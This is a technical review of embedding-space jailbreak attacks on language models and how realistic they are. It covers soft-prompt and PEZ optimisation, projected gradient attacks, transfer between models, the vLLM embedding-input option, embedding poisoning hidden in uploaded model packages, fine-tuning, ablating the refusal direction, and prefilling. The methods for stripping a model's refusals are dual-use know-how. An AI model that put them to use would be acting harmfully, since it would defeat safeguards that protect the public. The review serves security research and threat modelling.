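$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j E_j$$

When one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, this is exactly a token's embedding. The weights can change smoothly, so gradient descent works on them. To push the mixtures towards single tokens, Guo and colleagues drew them from a distribution called Gumbel-softmax:

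$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{(\theta_j + g_j)/T}}{\sum_k e^{(\theta_k + g_k)/T}}$$

The attack optimises the scores $\theta_j$. The $g_j$ are random numbers, and lowering the temperature $T$ brings each draw closer to a single token. At the end, the attacker samples real tokens from the softmax of the scores. Guo and colleagues warn that a sampled text can fail even when the loss on the mixtures is low, so they keep sampling until one works or they run out of tries.

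This was very effective against text classifiers. On a news-sorting task, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, called PEZ, designed to find readable prompts for image generators and classifiers. PEZ keeps an unconstrained vector in memory but never feeds it to the model. At each step it rounds the vector to the nearest token, computes the gradient at that token, and uses it to update the stored vector.

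The toy model shows why storing the vector helps. Start at the worst token, (−1, 0), and take signed steps of 0.4. The first step leads to (−0.6, 0.4), which is still closest to (−1, 0). A method that replaces the vector with the rounded token after every step would go back to the start and stay there forever. PEZ remembers (−0.6, 0.4), steps on to (−0.2, 0.8), and now rounds to (0, 1), the best token there is. (The model still refuses, of course.)

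Neither method did well against chat models. Zou and colleagues compared them with AutoPrompt and GCG on 100 individual harmful requests, with suffixes of 20 tokens and 500 steps each. The mixture and PEZ attacks each ran 16 suffixes side by side and kept the best. The success rates were:

| Method | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures (Guo and colleagues) | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ (Wen and colleagues) | 11% | 0% |
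| AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 99% | 56% |

An attack on a classifier only has to produce some wrong label, while a jailbreak has to make a particular sentence likely. Jailbreaks can therefore probably tolerate less error from converting a mixture into tokens.

### Projected gradient descent

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues made mixtures competitive in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) by dropping the random draws and optimising the weights directly, with two corrections after each gradient step.

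The gradient step can leave weights that are negative or don't add up to 1. The first correction moves them to the nearest valid mixture. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and a step produces the weights (0.7, 0.5, −0.1). The nearest valid mixture is (0.6, 0.4, 0), found by subtracting 0.1 from each weight and setting any negative result to zero. This correction often removes tokens from the mixture, whereas softmax weights never reach zero.

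The other correction limits how evenly the weight can be spread. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2$, which is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The mixture above has an index of 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, the correction moves the mixture away from the even mix to (0.8, 0.2, 0).

After every step, the method also takes the token with the largest weight at each position and tests the resulting suffix of real tokens. It returns the best suffix it tested, so the final mixture doesn't need to convert well into tokens.

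On Vicuna 7B, the attack reached a success rate of 87% after 60 seconds per prompt, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for Guo and colleagues' method. Geisler and colleagues say their attack is up to ten times faster than GCG for the same result. They processed 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time by 25, which is fair for someone attacking many prompts, but someone attacking only one would gain less. They scored success by keywords and tested only Vicuna and two Falcon models, leaving out Llama 2, on which the earlier methods had failed completely.

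It isn't clear that limiting the spread helps much. Adding the limit lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01, so the difference could be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the gain to the way they represent the mixtures.

In one run on a Falcon model, the corrections cut the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. But the search still sometimes went many steps without finding a better real suffix, and Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective token prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

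### Later methods

Two papers from 2025 change how the weights move. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that the conversion error stayed large despite Geisler and colleagues' limit on the spread. Its method multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. In its basic form, with $g_j$ now the gradient for weight $j$ and $\eta$ the step size, the update is

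$$\pi_j \leftarrow \frac{\pi_j \, e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_k \pi_k \, e^{-\eta g_k}}$$

The weights stay positive and sum to 1, so they need no correction. A penalty then measures how far each mixture is from the token with the largest weight in it. This penalty is the KL divergence, taken in the direction that stays finite, and it equals minus the logarithm of the largest weight. It is 0.69 when that weight is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

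*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps this penalty and optimises one suffix for many requests. Both papers also add an entropy term to the loss. As printed, this term has a positive coefficient, so it rewards spread-out mixtures, which the penalty discourages. The entropy term may be there to stop the search from settling on a token too early.

Even when a suffix consists of real tokens, typing its text may not reproduce them. Suppose the search chooses the tokens "hed" and "ge" next to each other. If the vocabulary has a token for "hedge", the tokenizer will use that one when someone types the word, so the model gets a different input from the one the attack optimised. To deal with this, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) converts the chosen tokens to text and tokenizes the text again.

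Other recent methods aim for text that also reads naturally. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their high perplexity. *RAID* (2025) optimises free vectors while steering the model's internal state away from directions associated with refusal. It then decodes the vectors into fluent text, using a critic to guide the choice of tokens.

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) uses the attacked model to convert vectors into text. It optimises free vectors in the usual way, puts them where a user's message would go, and starts the model's reply as if the model were about to summarise that message. Whatever the model writes next becomes the suffix. If the suffix fails, *LARGO* optimises again from the suffix's embeddings, for up to 15 rounds.

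The suffixes are ordinary prose on unrelated subjects, such as a word problem about reading speed. They worked on 42% of AdvBench requests for Llama 2 7B, 51% for Llama 2 13B and 79% for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. GCG worked on 39%, 20% and 54.5%. Li, Wang and Mao gave GCG the same suffix length of 200 tokens and the same number of search iterations as their own method. GCG's designers used 20 tokens and 500 steps, so GCG may not have performed at its best in this comparison.

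The scoring is also lenient, since an answer counts as a success if it contains keywords from the request and no refusal phrases. In one printed success, the model agrees to explain how to commit a crime, then starts by recommending patience, apparently because the suffix had thanked the reader for their patience.

A successful search took about 160 seconds on average on a fast graphics processor. The vector attack therefore loses much of its speed when the result has to be text, and the success rate on Llama 2 is far below the near-perfect cumulative rates for vectors.

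### Moving an attack to another model

Text attacks built on an open model often work on closed models too. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open Vicuna and Guanaco models at once, then tried it on commercial models of the time. It succeeded on 47.4% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4, 37.6% with Claude 1 and 1.8% with Claude 2. When they tried several suffixes on GPT-3.5, at least one worked for 86.6% of requests.

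These numbers may overstate how effective the attack is. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues also told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected the examples in the paper to stop working.

Attack vectors found on one model usually don't work on another. If the other model's embeddings have a different number of dimensions, it can't take the vectors as input. Even if the dimensions match, the vectors usually have no useful effect, because each model places its tokens differently in embedding space.

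The toy model shows this if we rotate everything by a quarter turn, so that a point $(x, y)$ moves to $(-y, x)$. The three tokens are now at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the new score is $-4x + 3y - 6$. Every token has the same score as before, so someone who can only type text can't distinguish the rotated model from the original. The attack on the original model added (0.5, 0.5) to the best token and raised its score from −2 to 1.5. In the rotated model, the same addition moves the best token from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5) and lowers its score from −2 to −2.5, slightly further toward refusal.

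Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They take a model that scores its input as $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal vector for input $x$ and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. A second model computes the same function, but its internal vectors are multiplied by a matrix $Q^{-1}$ and its weights are changed to compensate. Adding the same perturbation $\delta$ to each model's internal vector changes the first model's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ preserves the component of $\delta$ along $w$.

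If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack of a given length on the first model, the share $R$ of the effect that carries over has a mean of zero and a typical size of

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, about 1.2% of the effect carries over, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. By the paper's bound, the chance that even 10% carries over is below three in a billion.

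Real models aren't random rotations of each other, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They used eight language models in three groups, with the same embedding length within each group. They optimised a universal soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model, placed it in front of new AdvBench requests to the others, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. Some soft prompts were much stronger than others on the model they were built for, but even the strong ones mostly had no effect on the other models.

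An experiment with images gives cleaner evidence because Gupta and colleagues trained ten classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed. Altered pixels that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others, but changes to a classifier's internal vectors usually worked only on that classifier. Changes at the first layer sometimes carried over a little.

The exception is language models with closely matching internal geometry. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts could transfer between them. This presumably matters most for the many variants people make by retraining one open model, since light retraining may leave the embedding table nearly unchanged.

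Soft prompts do not always transfer between models, even when the models share a component. Wen and colleagues optimised soft prompts on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used them in an image generator with the same text encoder. The generated images resembled the target images less than those from PEZ's readable prompts did. On one dataset, the similarity scores were 0.41 for the soft prompts and 0.70 for PEZ. The soft prompts had apparently fitted the CLIP objective too closely to be useful for anything else.

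### Jailbreaks written by a compromised model

A vector attack can produce text without converting the vectors into tokens. Schwinn and colleagues again optimised universal vectors for Llama 2 on half of HarmBench's standard requests, then left them in place and asked the model to write jailbreaks, in plain language, for the other half. Without the vectors, Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks, and the success rate was 0%. With them, it wrote 200 texts per request, one at each optimisation step, and the success rate was 43.6%.

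In this scheme, the vectors stay on the attacker's computer. They only stop the model from refusing to help, and the resulting attack is ordinary text that any model can process. A company that accepts only text therefore blocks the vectors, but it may still receive prompts written with their help.

It is an open question whether such prompts would work on a closed model. Schwinn and colleagues think they might, but didn't test one. The 43.6% success rate also seems to be cumulative, like most figures in their paper, meaning that a request counts as a success if any of its 200 texts works. If every text had the same independent chance of success, about 0.3% each would be enough to produce that rate, though some requests were probably much easier than others. An attacker who needs dozens or hundreds of attempts per request is at a disadvantage against a company that can see them, filter them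 and close the account. The attacker could first test the texts on an open model and send only the ones that work there, which would help to the extent that text jailbreaks transfer between models.

The 0% baseline also shows only that Llama 2 normally refuses to write jailbreaks, which is little evidence of how good these ones are. A fairer comparison would be with jailbreaks written by a person, or by a model that never refused such requests. If those work equally well, this attack only adds another source of the kind of text closed models already face.

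## Who can feed a model vectors instead of text

Most people use a language model through an interface that accepts only text, so they cannot carry out an embedding-space attack. The danger therefore depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

The table compares five ways of reaching a model. Its last column concerns outside filters, meaning separate software that screens requests or answers.

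| Access | Can the attacker set the input vectors? | Can they compute gradients? | Can they remove outside filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chat service | No | No | No |
| Service that takes images or audio | Only through an encoder | Only on a copy, if the weights are public | No |
| Server that accepts prompt embeddings | Yes | Only on a copy, if the weights are public | No, but text filters can't read vectors |
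| Leaked weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Text-only services

An attacker who has optimised 20 vectors on an open model can't submit them to a text-only service. If they paste the numbers into the chat window, the service's tokenizer splits the digits into tokens, and the model receives them as text. Rounding the vectors to real tokens makes the attack ineffective, and vectors built for one model usually don't work on another. The service also returns no gradients. The attacker therefore has to use text attacks.

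Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that some proprietary models, including Claude at the time, let developers write the beginning of the reply through the API. An attacker can then type "Sure, here is a limerick", the kind of opening that an embedding-space attack has to optimise for. But this input is still text, and the company can filter it or withdraw the option.

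Zou and colleagues' paper is mainly about a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model so that its internal state is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. They tested it against an embedding-space attack, among others. In the caption of their results table, they call this attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". Elsewhere, they describe attacks on embeddings and internal states as proxies for worst-case assumptions about what an attacker can do.

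In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) disputed the circuit breaker results and broke the defence completely with a modified version of the attack. Schwinn had helped develop the attack, but he and Geisler call embedding-space attacks "unrealistically strong" for evaluating proprietary models and say they are mostly relevant to open-source ones.

The two groups agree that the attack is unrealistic against a closed model but useful as a test. The caption by Zou and colleagues, as written, also calls it unrealistic against open models, though they may have meant only the usual chat product. Schwinn and Geisler's narrower statement is easier to defend, because the language models that Zou and colleagues protected with circuit breakers were versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and anyone who downloads such a model can give it any vectors they like.

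Current services mostly offer text prompts, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce (2026). In *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, they argue that companies should also accept vectors, so that customers can adapt a model without retraining it.

The evidence comes from adapting Llama 3 8B to grade the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Optimised text prompts stopped improving after a small amount of training data, while soft prompts kept getting better. If companies follow this advice, embedding-space attacks will become more realistic against proprietary models.

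### Images and sound

A service that accepts images takes an almost continuous input. Typically, a separate encoder network turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a token embedding, and the software places them next to the text embeddings. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient through both networks and use it to adjust the pixels. The same method works in principle for a sound recording, which is also a list of numbers.

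The encoder limits the attacker, because the language model only receives vectors that the encoder can produce. If $g$ is the encoder, $x$ an image with $m$ pixel values and $e$ the embeddings of the request, then

$$\inf_{v} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, v),\, y\big) \;\le\; \min_{x \in [0,1]^m} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, g(x)),\, y\big)$$

as long as $v$ has as many rows as $g(x)$. The best free vectors are at least as good as the best image, but how much better they are depends on the encoder.

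The toy model with two-dimensional embeddings $(x, y)$ complies when $3x + 4y - 6$ is positive, and no token gets it to comply. Suppose we add an encoder that turns one grey pixel with brightness $p$, between 0 and 1, into the vector $(p, 1-p)$. The score is then $-2 - p$, so the model refuses at every brightness. If the encoder produces $(2p, 1)$ instead, the score is $6p - 2$, and the model complies for any pixel brighter than one third.

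Attacks through images worked before attacks through text did. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that models that take both images and text were vulnerable to altered images, while the text attacks of the time struggled. They conjectured that a better text attack might succeed, and later that year GCG did.

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against altered images on LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that takes images. They altered each picture to make the model start its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. They limited the change in each pixel value to about an eighth of its range, whereas the attack on embeddings had no limit. They labelled the answers to 133 harmful requests by hand and found that circuit breakers reduced the rate of compliance by 84%. A prompt telling the original model to avoid harmful answers didn't help.

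This suggests that a defence can help against altered images, but the result depends on how good the attack was. Schwinn and Geisler retested the defence only on the text models, where a few changes to the attack were enough to defeat it. A better image attack might defeat it too.

The test also relied on access to the weights, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have. The customer would have to use an open model to work out how to alter the image and hope that the result also works on the closed one, or adjust the image by trial and error using the service's answers. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, images altered to fool one classifier usually fooled another, but those classifiers shared their design and training data. A closed model may have a very different encoder. The service may also resize or compress uploads, which can destroy small changes.

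### Servers that accept embeddings

vLLM is a popular open-source inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests over a network. Its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that lets users send vectors in place of text. An earlier version of the page mentions this option only for the Completions API, which continues a given text. The current version also covers the Chat Completions API, where a message can contain vectors before, after or between pieces of text.

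This layout suits the attack well because a user could send "Write a limerick about my neighbour's hedge" as text and put 20 optimised vectors after it. For Llama 2 7B, the vectors take up 163,840 bytes at 16 bits per number, or about 218,000 characters in the text encoding that the server expects, which is smaller than many photos. In the Completions API, a user can also supply the entire input as vectors and so leave out any standing instructions to the model.

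The option is off by default, as Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* confirms. Both documents warn operators to turn it on only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. Following this warning also keeps strangers from sending attack vectors, though the warning isn't about jailbreaks.

A more serious bug gave operators another reason to be careful. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, some versions of vLLM didn't properly check files containing users' embeddings. Loading a specially made file could cause a write outside the allotted memory, which could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code on it. Version 0.11.1 fixed the bug. This ordinary software flaw had nothing to do with what the vectors meant to the model, but it was potentially much worse than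 a jailbreak, since an attacker who can run code on the server can do far more than make the model answer a request it should refuse.

Operators have legitimate reasons to accept vectors. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions embeddings that come from an image encoder or a document search system. NVIDIA lists caching frequent prompts and protecting confidential ones, among other uses. The confidentiality benefit is doubtful if the model is open and the embeddings are unaltered, because anyone with the embedding table can recover the text by looking up each vector.

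An operator could defend against the attack by rejecting every vector that isn't in the model's embedding table. This would also block soft prompts and the output of image encoders, so users could just as well send text.

A model server can accept embeddings without letting the public submit them. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a setup in which users send text to an intermediate program, which converts it into embeddings and sends them to the server. If users can reach only that program, they can't submit their own embeddings. According to the same page, NVIDIA's packaged server supports embedding input with vLLM but not with two other engines.

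If users can send vectors directly, filters on the request become much less useful. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo, another of its serving systems, checks the encoding and size of the vectors and then skips tokenization. A text filter has no text to check at that point. The operator can still screen the answer, which is text, or monitor the model's internal state while it generates the answer.

Zou and colleagues tested a small classifier that monitors a model's internal state and stops the answer when it detects signs of harmful content. On Llama 3 8B, the better of two such classifiers reduced the success rate of their embedding-space attack from 80.4% to 12.2%. They caution that the attack didn't try to evade the classifier, and Schwinn and Geisler later showed that this version of the attack was weak, so the real protection could be smaller. Still, someone attacking over a network can't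 switch the monitor off, as someone with the weights can.

The server doesn't return gradients, but this hardly matters if it runs an open model. The attacker can download the same model, optimise the vectors locally and send them to the server. This avoids the usual problem of moving vectors between models, because both copies have the same embedding space. But an attacker who can run the model locally often has little reason to attack someone else's server. It might be worthwhile if the server has a private fine-tuned version, or tools and documents the attacker wants to reach.

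With a private model, the attacker would have to work without gradients. Dubey and colleagues say that their random-noise attack requires only the ability to add noise to the model's input, not the weights or knowledge of the embeddings. This is true for someone who can intercept the embeddings inside the software. But on a server like vLLM, a user supplies finished vectors, so to send a noisy version of a request, they first need the embeddings of its tokens, which a company may keep secret.

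An attacker could instead send the request as text and put random vectors next to it, but Dubey and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiments all used open models they ran themselves. An attacker could also improve the vectors step by step using only the server's answers. Yang and colleagues say such methods work for adapting models to ordinary tasks, though generally less well than gradient-based methods. This search may need many requests, which would give the operator a chance to notice it.

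Yang and colleagues argue that accepting vectors need not fundamentally increase the risk of leaking the model, assuming that customers still can't see inside it. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, and to guard against them, a company that adopted the proposal would probably need to filter the model's answers, since its filters on requests couldn't read the vectors.

vLLM also has an option for image embeddings that a user has computed in advance. In *Unable to pass precomputed image embeddings to vLLM*, a thread on the project's forum, a user turns it on for a small Qwen model. A server with this option no longer relies on its own encoder to produce the vectors, which removes the limit that the encoder puts on an attacker.

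### Tampering with someone else's model

In embedding poisoning, the attacker alters a model's embedding step and gets someone else to run the model. Users type ordinary text, and hidden code changes the resulting vectors before they reach the first layer. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers describe this attack.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, collected 50 words that made Llama 2 7B refuse to write a tutorial and 50 that didn't. A linear classifier using the words' embeddings could distinguish the two groups with 97.5% accuracy. The attack learns to isolate the part of a word's embedding associated with refusal, then weakens it. The model still refuses if that part is weakened too little and answers a different question if it is weakened too much, so the method searches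 for an amount in between, using GPT-4o to check the answers. It succeeded on an average of 88.6% of AdvBench requests across five open models.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, make a simpler change. They shift the embeddings of the words that most clearly mark a request as harmful, increasing the shift until they find the range in which the model stops refusing but still understands the request. This worked on an average of 96.4% of 150 harmful requests across six open models. Neither method needs gradients through the attacked model, although Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent to train the step that isolates the refusal-related part of an embedding.

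Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker prepares a list of requests with a suitable shift for each. The attacker hides this list and some code among a model's files, then uploads the package to a platform such as Hugging Face as if it were a normal model. When a user's request matches one on the list, the code applies the stored shift. Other requests go through unchanged. The model's weights are also unchanged, so comparing them with the originals does not reveal the attack.

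Both papers understate what an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, but their method starts from the embeddings of 100 words, which come from the model's embedding table. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know which harmful request a set of vectors stands for, yet their algorithm takes the request as an input. Yuan and colleagues say the injected code needs no guidance from the weights, but they also say they chose open models because changing embeddings requires full access to the parameters.

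For an open model, these requirements are easy to meet, but getting an operator to run the attacker's code is hard. By default, vLLM doesn't run code that comes with a downloaded model, according to Red Hat. Some people turn this protection off, as the user in the forum thread about image embeddings did. Some careless operators would plausibly run a malicious package, especially if it imitated a popular model.

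It is less clear why an attacker in this position would use embeddings. Code that runs inside a server may be able to copy users' conversations or steal passwords, which is worse than disabling refusals. An attacker who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can retrain one and upload the new weights without hiding any code. Poisoning the embeddings has an advantage over retraining mainly when the operator compares the weights with the official ones but doesn't inspect the rest of the package.

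The harm is also limited because the code, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, responds only to harmful requests, so it mostly affects people who were already looking for a harmful answer. The main victim would be a company that offers the poisoned model to the public and relies on its refusals. Both the request and the answer are still ordinary text, so the company's filters outside the model can still check them.

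### Leaked and downloaded weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer, pass it any vectors, compute gradients, and leave out any filter they don't want. They don't need a server option that accepts vectors or a victim's system to attack.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that consumer hardware is enough for many malicious uses and that the danger grows as open models improve. In January 2024, the open model Mixtral 8x7B ranked seventh on a popular chatbot leaderboard. The largest open models need more than consumer hardware, and computing gradients takes more memory than running a model, but an attacker can rent the necessary machines.

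Anyone who obtained a company's leaked private weights could attack the model in the same way. A leak could be more damaging than a planned release, because a company that expects to offer only a text service may rely heavily on outside filters and on closing abusive accounts, and a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids both. A developer who plans to publish weights knows from the start that users can remove outside filters.

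## What the attack adds when the attacker already holds the weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can change the model itself as well as its input. They can retrain it, edit out the part that produces refusals, write the start of its answers, or download a copy that someone else has altered. The danger of their using an embedding-space attack therefore depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what these methods allow.

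An attacker will presumably use the cheapest method that works. If the existing methods cost $C_1, \dots, C_k$ in money and effort, a new method with cost $C_{\text{new}}$ saves the attacker

$$\min(C_1, \dots, C_k) - \min(C_1, \dots, C_k, C_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose retraining a model costs 20 dollars and editing it costs 5. A new attack that costs 2 dollars saves 3 dollars over editing, but it saves nothing if a free download does the same job. Real methods also differ in how often they work and how good the answers are, so price alone isn't enough to compare them.

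### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, in this case examples of it complying with harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their attack on Llama 2 7B chat. For the attack, they optimised universal vectors on 130 AdvBench requests and tested them on the other 390. For the fine-tuning, they used 100 conversations from among those rated most harmful in a public Anthropic collection of people's attempts to provoke an AI assistant. They trained for 50 steps with QLoRA, which compresses and freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

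The fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 88.8%. The universal vectors matched this after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that their attack requires considerably less computation than fine-tuning, with the same or higher success rates.

The lead in success rate depends on when the attack stops. The 93.6% was reached partway through the run, and by the end even the best configuration succeeded on only 89.7% of the unseen requests. Only one figure is reported for fine-tuning, so we don't know whether more training would have raised it. An attacker can pick the best stopping point for either method, but only by testing the model along the way.

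The iteration counts are also hard to compare. Each fine-tuning step used ten examples per GPU, so 50 steps on one GPU cover 500 examples. The universal attack minimises the average loss over all 130 requests. If every iteration goes through all of them, 30 iterations cover 3,900 requests, nearly eight times as many. Requests are shorter than whole conversations, which would narrow the gap, but the attack's lower iteration count doesn't show that it needs less computation.

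The paper's claim of "significantly less memory (25%)" could mean that the attack uses a quarter of the memory or a quarter less, and the paper reports no measurements. A quarter would be plausible compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with a common optimiser stores four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), while the attack stores only the weight. But QLoRA avoids most of this extra storage by freezing the original weights, and both QLoRA and the attack have to backpropagate through the whole network. A fourfold saving over QLoRA would therefore need some other explanation, such as a smaller batch.

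The 88.8% also doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 390, since 346 is 88.7% and 347 is 89.0%. It matches 462 out of 520, so the team may have tested the fine-tuned model on the entire set. That would be fair, because the model hadn't trained on any of these requests, but the two methods would then have been tested on slightly different sets of requests.

The final version of the paper gives the same 88.8% for fine-tuning, even though the team had by then switched to HarmBench requests and a judge model. The attack's figures did change: it now matches fine-tuning after 9 iterations and reaches 91.6% after 20. The old fine-tuning figure was probably left in the text, in which case the final version compares results from two different benchmarks. It is also possible that the fine-tuned model scored 88.8% on both tests by coincidence.

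The attacked model may also have had an advantage, because it seems to have continued from the target opening. Schwinn and colleagues don't specify whether the fine-tuned model got the same opening.

The test supports the claim that universal vectors can remove refusals from Llama 2 7B about as well as a quick, small fine-tuning run. It doesn't show which method is better in general, because it covers only one model and one fine-tuning recipe, and the training conversations weren't written for this purpose. Fine-tuning on other data or for longer might work better.

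The small toxicity classifier also rated the attacked answers as more toxic than the fine-tuned model's. But it mainly detects explicit language, and the team found that it often missed subtler harm. A higher toxicity score also doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is more useful to an attacker.

### Removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to disable refusals without any training. Between layers, a model has a vector for each position in the text. The researchers averaged these vectors over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that distinguishes the two groups.

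If $r$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from an internal vector $x$ gives

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

For example, if $r = (0, 1)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the result is $(3, 0)$. The model loses only the information along $r$.

Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations stopped most refusals in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it declined because yoga can be dangerous. Since the intervention works both ways, the direction seems to cause refusals, not just accompany them.

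An attacker can make the same change permanent by editing the weights so that no layer adds anything along $r$, which Arditi and colleagues show is mathematically equivalent. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the edit costs less than five dollars in computing. The attacker needs harmful requests, but not harmful answers or gradients.

On HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions that include safety guidelines) and 79.9% without it. For the 70B version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Someone who runs the model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones here.

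The universal vectors' 91.6% on HarmBench can't be compared directly with Arditi and colleagues' 79.9%, because the scoring differed. They scored a single answer to the bare request. The universal-vector attack also used the agreeable opening and may have been allowed several tries.

Dubey and colleagues tested both kinds of method alongside random noise. On Llama 3.1 8B, soft prompts got the model to comply with 58 of the 100 requests, a more elaborate method of removing refusal directions with 92, and a method that switches off neurons linked to refusal with 87. Across the four models that don't already comply with almost every request, the averages were 79%, 94% and 92%, respectively.

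Most of that difference comes from Llama and Phi-4-mini, while on Qwen2.5 all three methods scored between 94% and 96%. The soft prompts in this study also seem to have been weak. So the result is some evidence that changing the model works better than changing the input, but stronger soft prompts could reverse the result.

Dubey and colleagues describe the two methods that change the model as computationally demanding, but much of the time goes into preparation, which the attacker does once per model. They found that after this preparation, answers took about as long as with their own random-noise attack. For an attacker who wants a thousand answers, the preparation would therefore add little time per answer.

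The weight edit's effect on model quality is better documented than that of embedding-space attacks. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests before and after editing. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. Every model scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama 3 70B's score fell by 2.3 points. The researchers note that this test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

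Schwinn and colleagues didn't test the model's abilities, so it isn't clear whether the embedding attack or a permanent edit to the weights damages them more. An attacker can at least leave the adversarial vectors out of ordinary requests, which don't need them, whereas a permanent edit affects every answer.

An attack on the input may weaken the same refusal signal that the weight edit removes. Arditi and colleagues compared one token suffix that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing with random suffixes of the same length. The signal along the refusal direction stayed high after a random suffix but fell to about the level of a harmless request after the effective one. Some of the components that normally produce the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. But the test covered only one suffix on one small model and did not include free vectors.

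Later work has qualified the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly computed the direction from random groups of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and got nearly the same result each time (an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical). It also compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The resulting direction was rather different, with a similarity of only 0.39 to a reference direction, against 0.70 for directions from the usual comparison. The usual direction may therefore represent harmful requests more than refusal in general, a possibility that Arditi and colleagues had left open. This makes little difference to an attacker as long as removing the usual direction stops the model from refusing.

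The edit also no longer takes much skill. *WRDO* (2026) notes that it is made only once and adds no overhead when the model runs, and that public tools now automate the whole process.

### Prefilling and ready-made copies

Prefilling is an even simpler method, in which the attacker writes the agreeable opening into the model's answer instead of optimising vectors to produce it. Anyone who runs the model can easily do this, although the model may still refuse in the next sentence.

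Schwinn and colleagues don't report an important baseline, prefilling alone, in which the unattacked model continues from the opening. We therefore can't tell how much of the success came from the vectors and how much from the opening.

People also publish copies of open models with the refusals removed, so anyone who can run a model can use one without doing that work themselves. The quality varies, and a copy from a stranger may contain other changes, but someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can try several.

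Universal vectors are easy to share too. Twenty vectors for Llama 2 7B take up about 160 kilobytes, while a complete altered copy of the model takes up about 14 gigabytes. A refusal direction for the same model is even smaller, at about 8 kilobytes, because it is a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

| Method | Preparation | What the attacker has to supply | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
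| Embedding-space attack | Seconds for one request, longer for universal vectors | Requests and agreeable openings | Only while the vectors are in the input |
| Fine-tuning | A short training run | Usually harmful requests with answers | Permanent |
| Removing the refusal direction | Running the model on a few hundred requests | Harmful and harmless requests | Permanent, or only while switched on |
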